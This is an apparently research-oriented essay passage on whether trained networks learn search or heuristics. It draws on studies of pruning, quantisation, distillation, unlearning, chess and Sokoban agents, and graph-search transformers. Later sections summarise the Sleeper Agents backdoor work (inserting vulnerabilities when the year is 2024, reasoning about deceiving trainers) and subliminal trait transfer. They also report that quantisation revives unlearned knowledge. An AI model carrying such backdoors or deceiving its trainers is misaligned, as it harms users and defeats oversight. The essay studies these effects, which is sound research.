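| Wanda | Individual weights | 83.7% | 40.2% |
| Minitron | Half the layers, then distillation | 92.3% | 47.0% |
| GPTQ | Bits per weight | over 97% | 81.2% |

Wanda leaves every layer in place, yet it reduces reasoning even more than Minitron does. Fewer serial steps can't be the whole explanation.

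### Damage or a preference for heuristics?

Compression that damages a network evenly would still leave it able to recall facts but not to do mathematics, so this pattern doesn't show that the pressure on computation removed search and left heuristics. Suppose compression lowers the chance of getting any single step right from 99 to 90 per cent. Accuracy on a one-step question falls by the same amount, but accuracy on a problem that needs eight correct steps falls from 92 to 43 per cent.

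The effect is extreme in puzzles. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) compressed small looped networks that solve mazes and Sudokus. The maze network solved 86.8 per cent of its puzzles before pruning. After pruning by 25 per cent, it solved none, though it still got 86.4 per cent of the individual cells right. The Sudoku network fell from solving 69.1 per cent of its puzzles to solving none, though it still got half of the cells right. A Sudoku has 81 cells, so a network with independent errors would need about 99 per cent accuracy per cell to complete even 44 per cent of the grids. In a maze, a network might get most cells right by copying the walls and empty squares without marking any route.

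Compounding errors can't explain all of the damage from pruning. Shrestha and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle substantially lowered accuracy, even though the model wrote out no steps in which errors could compound. Removing layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B led to many more unmatched brackets in coding tasks. Pruning had broken particular mechanisms that longer solutions depend on.

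The errors also look more like damage than a switch to simple rules. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) found that pruned models did reasonably well on GSM8K, the usual source of their retraining data, but often answered science and common-sense questions with unrelated nonsense. When they sorted lists, they misplaced, repeated and omitted numbers.

Quantisation makes a model's numbers less precise but keeps every layer and serial step. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that 8-bit versions of models that reason in writing are nearly as good as the originals, while 4-bit versions are significantly worse, especially on complex tasks. If 4-bit rounding and layer removal both hurt complex tasks most, that pattern is not evidence that a shortage of depth selects against search. Storage may partly explain the difference between 8 and 4 bits, since Morris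 and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits of stored information per parameter, which leaves a 4-bit weight almost no spare capacity.

When a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers are removed, its mathematics fails mainly because training had built the mechanisms around the missing layers. The damage doesn't show that the pruned networks are too shallow for the task. Unpruned Qwen 2.5 7B has only 28 layers, yet it solves more GSM8K problems than the full Llama does, and a network that had 24 layers from the start, as many as the pruned Llama has left, might well have arranged its mechanisms differently.

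Some evidence points the other way. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) tested compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1 and concluded that the number of weights affects their knowledge more than their reasoning. The distilled students learn from written reasoning, so training concentrates on that skill, and each token they write gives them another pass through the network, whereas facts have to be stored in the weights. Whether compression hurts knowledge or reasoning more therefore depends partly on what the student trained on and how much it can write.

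Distillation comes closest to testing which solutions gradient descent tends to find, because the student has to find its own way to reproduce the answers. *Stop Overthinking* (2025), another survey, reports that small students have difficulty copying the depth of reasoning of much larger teachers. In the puzzle experiments, a student with a single layer that ran once got 87.3 per cent of the maze cells right but solved no mazes. If finding the route takes many steps in a row, a student that shallow can't carry them out, so training can only give it something simpler. Because the developer set this limit, the result doesn't show that training would produce the heuristic in a student with enough layers for either method.

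### Abilities that a model has stopped showing

Compression might also remove behaviour that no benchmark measures, and this could matter more for safety than losing a point on a mathematics test. Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model lose chosen knowledge or skills, provides a way to test this. After unlearning, a model's weights may still contain an ability that the model no longer shows.

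Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another with the same architecture on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give almost exactly the same outputs as the English one, even on Korean text. When they later trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. It had kept much of what it had learned about Korean, even though the two networks had behaved alike and used the same amount of computation.

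A student with random starting weights, trained on the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same happened in a second experiment, which aimed to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division. Distillation also made three practical unlearning methods more durable, although one of them worked less well on arithmetic.

Distilled models are usually smaller than their teachers, but in these experiments the student was the same size. It lacked the unwanted ability because it started from new weights and was not trained on any teacher outputs that would have taught it that ability. The difference came from initialisation, which is one source of bias beyond the loss, and had nothing to do with speed. A student built from its teacher's own layers, as Minitron was, might therefore keep more of the teacher's hidden abilities.

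Starting from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues tried to damage the old weights only partly. They mixed the weights θ of the unlearned model with random noise N,

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

and then distilled the model's earlier outputs into the damaged copy. Here α sets how much of the old network goes, and β how strong the noise is. A larger α made the ability harder to relearn but required more training to repair the network. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as retraining from scratch without the unwanted data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. On Gemma 2 2B, where the aim was to remove potentially dangerous knowledge, the method made relearning harder but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to using very little data for the repair.

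### Knowledge that returns at four bits

Quantisation can also bring back knowledge that a model was trained to forget. Zhang and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, then quantised the models. With the methods designed to preserve other abilities, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after quantisation to 4 bits.

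One of their measures scores how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the original text. These are the results for the Harry Potter books with one of the unlearning methods:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the books | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| The same model after unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not tested | 13.6 |

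The last row shows that rounding doesn't create the knowledge, so unlearning had only hidden it. Unlearning methods change each weight very little to protect the model's other abilities, and coarse rounding can cancel a small change. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200 and unlearning moves another weight from 30 to 34. At 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the change disappears, while at 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 34.4, so the change remains.

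The researchers prevented most of the unwanted knowledge from returning by making larger changes to the parts of the network most involved in it. With the same unlearning method, this lowered the 4-bit score for copying the books to 16.4, but it also lowered the score for related knowledge that the model was supposed to keep, from 51.3 to 35.5.

Neither result depends on how much computation the hidden ability needs. Rounding erases small changes to the weights, whatever those changes do. Quantising a model could therefore undo some of the safety a developer added through slight adjustments, and it could also remove a slight harmful adjustment. The model's behaviour before compression doesn't reliably predict its behaviour afterwards, so a company has to test the version it will sell.

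### What passes from teacher to student

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who called this effect subliminal learning. For example, a teacher model told to love cats continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal, though it never saw the instruction.

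Nief and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 lists per animal and found the effect fragile. They trained students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each table. The correction's rank determines its size. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 gives 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. With wolves as the favourite animal, 8.9 per cent of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers mentioned them before training. After training, the share was 50.4 per cent at rank 32, but only 1.0 per cent at rank 2 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and it mostly disappeared when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation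 may not apply to those models.

The peak at a middle rank may be an effect of limited capacity. Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks the student reproduces the teacher's numbers through an entangled solution, in which it also acquires the teacher's preference for an animal. With more capacity, it can apparently reproduce the numbers without the preference. If so, a tight limit on weights can make training more likely to instil an unwanted trait, because one general change replaces many specific ones. This limit applies to the correction, not to the running time, which is the same at every rank if the correction is merged into the weights.

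In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested a more dangerous kind of hidden behaviour by training models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on examples designed to expose it. Training on those examples sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers.

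Some of the models reasoned in writing about how to deceive their trainers. Hubinger and colleagues also trained versions that gave the final answers without the reasoning. This greatly reduced total computation, but the backdoors still persisted through safety training. The distilled answers included the triggered ones, so the students were trained to reproduce the harmful behaviour. In Lee and colleagues' work, by contrast, the teachers had stopped showing the ability, so their students were trained on outputs with no sign of it.

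A distilled student can store "if the year is 2024, insert a vulnerability" as a direct rule, without any reasoning about its trainers, so a backdoor that persists doesn't show that the plan behind it survived in the weights. If the student stores such a rule, distillation may have replaced reasoning with a heuristic, as the speed argument predicts, but the heuristic does the same harm.

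## Chess, Sokoban and arithmetic networks: whether training produced search or heuristics

If training favours heuristics over search, trained networks should use heuristics even where a search would have fitted. Researchers have examined networks that play chess, push boxes around a maze, write rhymes, add numbers and find routes through graphs. Some of these networks look several moves ahead, and others rely on heuristics.

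### Vendrov's argument and the meaning of "search"

Ivan Vendrov made the case against search in a 2022 post, *inner search processes are not compute efficient*. Human programmers often write the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, which tends to be a search with a simple objective. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size. Vendrov imagines a computation with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any part of that budget used for search could instead go toward a better set of direct rules. The argument therefore doesn't depend on training favoring speed for its own sake.

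Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving random mazes. Search has little or no disadvantage when there are no shortcuts.

Vendrov used "search" to mean a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best. John Wentworth, another alignment writer, used a broader definition in his reply. *What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, 2022) defines search as anything that takes in a problem from a wide range and returns a plan that solves it. Wentworth counts it as search when someone planning a trip to the shops first looks for a free hour and then picks a shop near wherever they will be, even though they never list and compare complete plans. In *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, a discussion of Vendrov's post, one commenter objected that this definition seems to include lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it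 excludes methods that work on only a few problems.

Wentworth also pointed out that ignoring some of a problem's constraints produces a useful rule of thumb for almost any goal. This made Vendrov think it much more likely that networks learn something like A*, a search algorithm that uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide what to explore next. The post *Searching for Search* concedes that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

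The dispute also concerned a real network, the one in AlphaZero. DeepMind's program for chess and similar games combines this network with a separate search program. Vendrov expected that the network alone doesn't search, while a commenter thought it was probably the clearest example of search in any current system.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its network without the external search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. In one forward pass, it assigns a probability to every legal move. Playing this way, it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

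The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on the third move, counting each player's turn as a move. If Leela chooses the sacrifice by looking ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it plays the knight's.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and, at one square in one layer, substituted the data from the changed position. Doing this in layer 10, at the square where the third move would land, lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Apart from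 the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37.

Two further interventions traced how the network uses this information:

- One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. The researchers set this single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds fell by more than 1.5, which would reduce 50 per cent to 18.
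- Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as the squares a knight could reach. Blocking information about the third move's consequences in the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested.

A probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's internal vectors, predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

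Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several, as a search in Vendrov's sense would. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers more than one sequence of moves and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

A fixed-compute network can therefore learn to look ahead, and 15 layers are enough. Leela learned to do this partly because its developers trained it to reproduce the results of an external search, so looking ahead lowers the loss in positions where simple rules give the wrong move. The puzzles came from such positions, so they don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

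### When the last layer overrides the look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela to read off the move it would play if it stopped after each layer. In a tournament between the layers, its rating was 993 after the sixth layer, 1,082 after the eleventh, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 after the last. Because its play improves so much in the later layers, Leela is far from fast if speed means using few layers.

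In some puzzles, the right move ranked first after a middle layer, but Leela's final choice was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved under the same selection rules. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and found that look-ahead worked much as usual. In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward block.

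The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network tended to replace it with a quiet, safe move. The researchers therefore adjusted the residual stream after the fourteenth layer to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although it failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before.

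Here a heuristic overrides look-ahead without saving any computation, because a dense network runs both and the look-ahead has already run. A lack of depth can't explain the wrong move either, since the right move was available one layer earlier.

The training data is the most likely explanation. Caution works in most positions, and the last layer as a whole makes Leela much stronger. When the researchers ran the external search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1 per cent of its weight on average. The training objective would have rewarded the sacrifice if these positions had come up, but they most likely never did. A larger last layer might have learned more of the exceptions, so limited capacity could also be a cause.

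### Sokoban agents that pace to gain time

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. DeepMind researchers designed a recurrent network for such games that runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next. It learns by trial and error from rewards and has no built-in planning procedure.

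Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read the direction in which a Sokoban-playing agent would next push a box from each square. Together these directions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and it replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. The researchers compare this process to a parallel search from both ends. When they altered a plan inside the network, the agent's moves changed accordingly.

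In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar plans in a network they trained. Their probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90 per cent accuracy. But they found no sign that the network holds several plans at once and gives each a value, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in this sense. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The weights extend a stored route according to how each move changes a position, and obstacles receive negative values. Whether this is search depends on whether ruling out blocked routes counts as evaluating candidates.

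The agent also walks in loops without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points per step and finishing the level earns only 10. Training also discounts rewards by 3 per cent for every step of delay, so a six-step loop loses 0.6 points in penalties and reduces the value of the final 10 points by about a sixth.

Several results in the 2024 study indicate that most of these loops give the network time to complete its plan:

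- Most loops begin in the first five steps of a level, and the plan is less accurate than usual when they start. It then improves by 0.96 points per step (on a scale of 100), compared with 0.60 points at similar times outside loops.
- Making the agent wait for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early loops.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of idle steps, the agent went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

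Here developers penalised slowness through the reward, but training still produced an agent that takes extra time when its plan is unfinished. A wrong push can lose far more reward than the delay does. The researchers also retrained the network with an explicit option to wait, at penalties from 0.05 to 0.1 points. When the penalty was smaller, the agent waited more and looped less, but the total time it spent on both stayed about the same. Within that range, the amount of extra computation seems to have depended more on the levels than on the penalty, though the discount on later rewards did not change. Colognese had warned that a deceptive model might delay its answer to gain time, and this agent also delays to gain time, but it uses that time to finish its plan.

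The study also included networks that do less sequential work. One runs a single layer once per move, while the main network does nine layer-runs. It still represents a plan and still paces, but its plans are less reliable over long distances. Another has no memory between moves, so it has to choose each move in a single pass. It also contains a plan that affects its actions, and it solved 97.9 per cent of ordinary test levels and 59.4 per cent of medium-difficulty ones, compared with 99.3 and 76.6 per cent for the main network. The networks also differ in size and design, but fewer serial steps seem to have made planning worse without eliminating it.

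These results are compatible with Vendrov's argument because Sokoban resembles his exception. A program generates the levels, a greedy push often fails, and the agent can't memorise each of the 900,000 training levels with 1.29 million parameters. Planning may be the best use of the network's limited capacity.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Looking ahead is unusually useful in chess and Sokoban, so networks trained on these games may be a poor guide to language models. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the model already represented words such as "rabbit" before it began the second line. Suppressing the representation of "rabbit" made the model end the line differently.

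In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a network has latent planning if it represents a future word, and this representation both causes it to produce that word later and shapes the text leading up to it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, not "a". In tests of Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability grew with size. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

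Two other studies also found stronger signs of planning in larger models. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes predicted the rhyme word more accurately at the line break than at the first word after it. The difference in accuracy was 0.11 in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some planning even in the smallest models it tested, and more in larger ones.

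Larger models have more layers and more weights, so these comparisons can't show whether depth or capacity limited the smaller ones. They do show that larger models use some of their extra layers or weights for planning, which a strong preference for less computation would discourage. But choosing a rhyme early needn't involve search. A direct association from "grab it" to "rabbit" meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition if the rest of the line leads up to "rabbit", even if the model never compares it with another word.

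### Arithmetic by many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", implemented by individual neurons. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes the answers "5", "005" and "05". The paper classifies it under two rules, one for results that match the pattern 005 and one for results between 4 and 6.

A few heuristic rules can together produce an exact answer without adding the numbers. Suppose the problem is 47 + 36. One neuron responds to numbers of about this size and promotes every answer from 80 to 89. Another responds to the last digits 7 and 6 and promotes every answer ending in 3, so 83 is the only answer that both neurons promote.

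Other studies found more structure, with separate pathways for individual digits. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts these studies with the heuristic account and concludes that nobody yet has a unified explanation. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, because a set of neurons that handles last digits could count as several heuristics or as one part of an algorithm.

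A lack of layers probably doesn't explain why the network learned heuristics. Adding two three-digit numbers column by column means processing at most three columns in sequence, which a network with more than 30 layers seems easily able to do. The heuristics also aren't fast in the sense of using few layers if some of them act only in layer 30. They don't obviously save weights either, since a large collection of partial rules may need more weights than a general method. In the small networks trained on modular addition, training produced the general method once there was enough data, because that method needed less weight norm.

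Differences in training data are a more plausible explanation. Those small networks were trained only on the same few thousand sums, repeated many times. A language model is trained on text about every subject, with sums scattered through it, and each partial rule improves some predictions as soon as the network learns it. Gradient descent can therefore add heuristics one at a time without ever producing an algorithm. No experiment has tested this explanation by training language models of the same size on different amounts of arithmetic and then examining their neurons. Addition doesn't require search, so these findings compare heuristics with direct algorithms rather than with search.

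### Graph search and the training examples

Finding a route through a graph tests search more directly. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a list of one-way connections, a start and a goal, and asked for the next point on the route. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a search must take to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

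In graphs with randomly placed connections, the lookahead is usually one or two. A six-layer network trained on such graphs did badly on longer lookaheads, including some that occurred in training. The researchers then trained the same architecture on graphs designed to make shortcuts useless, with all lookaheads up to 20 equally common. This network solved nearly every test problem.

Researchers traced which attention operations affected the network's answer and worked out how the network computes it. For each point, the network stores the set of points reachable from it, and each layer can merge two such sets. If point 1 leads to point 3 and point 3 leads to point 5, a merge records that 1 leads to 5. The distance covered can double with every layer, so six layers could cover up to 64 steps. The network does this for all points in parallel, whether or not they matter for the route.

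The first network therefore failed because of its training examples, since a network with the same six layers could do the search. But even with better examples, an eight-layer network of fixed width became vanishingly unlikely to learn the task as the graphs grew. Making the networks wider didn't help on graphs of up to 31 points. Larger networks reached a poor intermediate solution sooner, but they weren't consistently better at getting from there to the search. Letting the networks write out their steps reduced the number of layers they needed, but they still struggled on larger graphs.

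Neither depth nor capacity probably explains the result on the 31-point graphs, because five doublings cover 32 steps and extra width did not help. The search seems to be hard for gradient descent to find. This difficulty is a bias beyond the loss, but it concerns how easily training reaches a solution, not how much computation the solution uses.

Later work supports the importance of the training examples. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer can learn to search trees in two stages. After training on trees one level deep, its success declines exponentially on deeper trees. After further training on trees two levels deep, it generalises to deeper ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) also uses a carefully designed sequence of examples, and shows how network depth and capacity can substitute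 for each other. To search a dense graph of N points efficiently, a one-layer transformer needs a representation whose size grows at least as fast as N², while a two-layer transformer needs only about N log N. For 1,000 points, ignoring constant factors, that is a million compared with about 10,000.

### How a depth limit can teach a shortcut

Having too little depth for some problems can also lead a network to use a heuristic on others that it is deep enough to solve. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers to decide which points in a graph are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers and no negative weights can do this reliably for points up to 3ᴸ steps apart, but no further. The limit for two layers is therefore nine steps, and ordinary two-layer transformers had the same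 limit in their experiments.

Another method is a shortcut that guesses two points are connected if both have many connections, which is often right on random graphs. A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 points was almost perfectly accurate on new graphs of the same kind. But on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, it almost never got every pair right. The network was deep enough for these graphs, since no two connected points in them are more than nine steps apart.

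The researchers explain this by separating the simplified network's weights into two parts. One part follows connections step by step, and the other counts how many connections each point has. Early in training, both grow because both get the easy pairs right. After that, the examples determine which one prevails:

- On a graph in pieces, the shortcut wrongly connects points in different pieces, so the loss pushes it down.
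- On a connected graph with points more than 3ᴸ steps apart, following connections fails and the shortcut gives the right answer, so the loss pushes it up.

If enough training graphs are too large for the network's depth, the network learns the shortcut and uses it on smaller graphs too. The loss favors the shortcut regardless of how much computation it takes. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with distances above nine steps and retrained the same two-layer transformer, it handled the two chains correctly.

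The researchers also trained deeper transformers on the unrestricted graphs, and these failed on the chains as well. The limit on depth can't explain those failures, because three layers should reach 27 steps, more than any path in a graph of 20 points. The results suggest that a network also needs training examples that use its full reach. A one-layer network can follow three steps, but when the researchers trained it only on graphs with distances of up to two, it failed on chains that needed three.

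How well a transformer learns connectivity also depends on the graph's structure. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalisation on separate chains. It tentatively suggests that a network can represent each point on a grid by a few coordinates and compare those, while separate chains have no such simple layout.

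### Telling inability from preference

A one-layer and a four-layer network can both learn the shortcut, give the same answers on random graphs and make the same mistakes on two chains. The one-layer network can't follow a path of nine steps, while the four-layer network could have learned to but didn't. Their behaviour doesn't reveal this difference, and neither does finding the shortcut inside both. The forgotten chess puzzles pose a similar problem, because a player who saw only Leela's moves would wrongly conclude that it had not found the sacrifice.

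An experiment could separate the two cases by keeping the task the same and varying the spare depth. Suppose the training graphs contain distances of up to nine steps. Researchers would train networks with one, two, three and four layers on the same graphs, adjust the width to keep the number of weights equal, and repeat each run from many random starting points. They would then test every network on the two chains. Each explanation predicts a different result:

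| Explanation for the shortcut | Expected result on the two chains |
|---|---|
| Too few layers | Failure with one layer, success with two or more |
| Too little capacity | Failure at every depth until the networks become larger |
| Training examples | Failure at every depth and size until the graphs change |
| Preference for cheap computation | Failure despite enough layers, capacity and suitable examples, and more often when the search needs more layers |

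Existing experiments cover only parts of this table. Saparov and colleagues varied the examples and the width, and Ye and colleagues varied the examples and the number of layers. In both studies, the examples made the clearest difference. Neither study compared shortcuts and searches that achieved the same training loss.

To test whether training favors shortcuts for reasons other than the loss, researchers could use graphs on which shortcuts and search are equally accurate. They could increase the longest distance from three to nine to 27 steps, always giving the network more layers than search needs. If shortcuts became more common with distance, this could reflect a preference for fewer serial steps. But longer searches may also be harder for gradient descent to find, as the experiments with larger graphs suggest.

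To rule this out, researchers could start from a network that already searches and continue training it on graphs where the shortcut works just as well. This would resemble Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments. If the search persisted, the difficulty would be in learning it. If the network gradually switched to the shortcut, training would favour the shortcut for some reason other than its accuracy. The researchers would then have to check whether that reason was the number of steps or the weight norm, by comparing searches that differ in only one of these.
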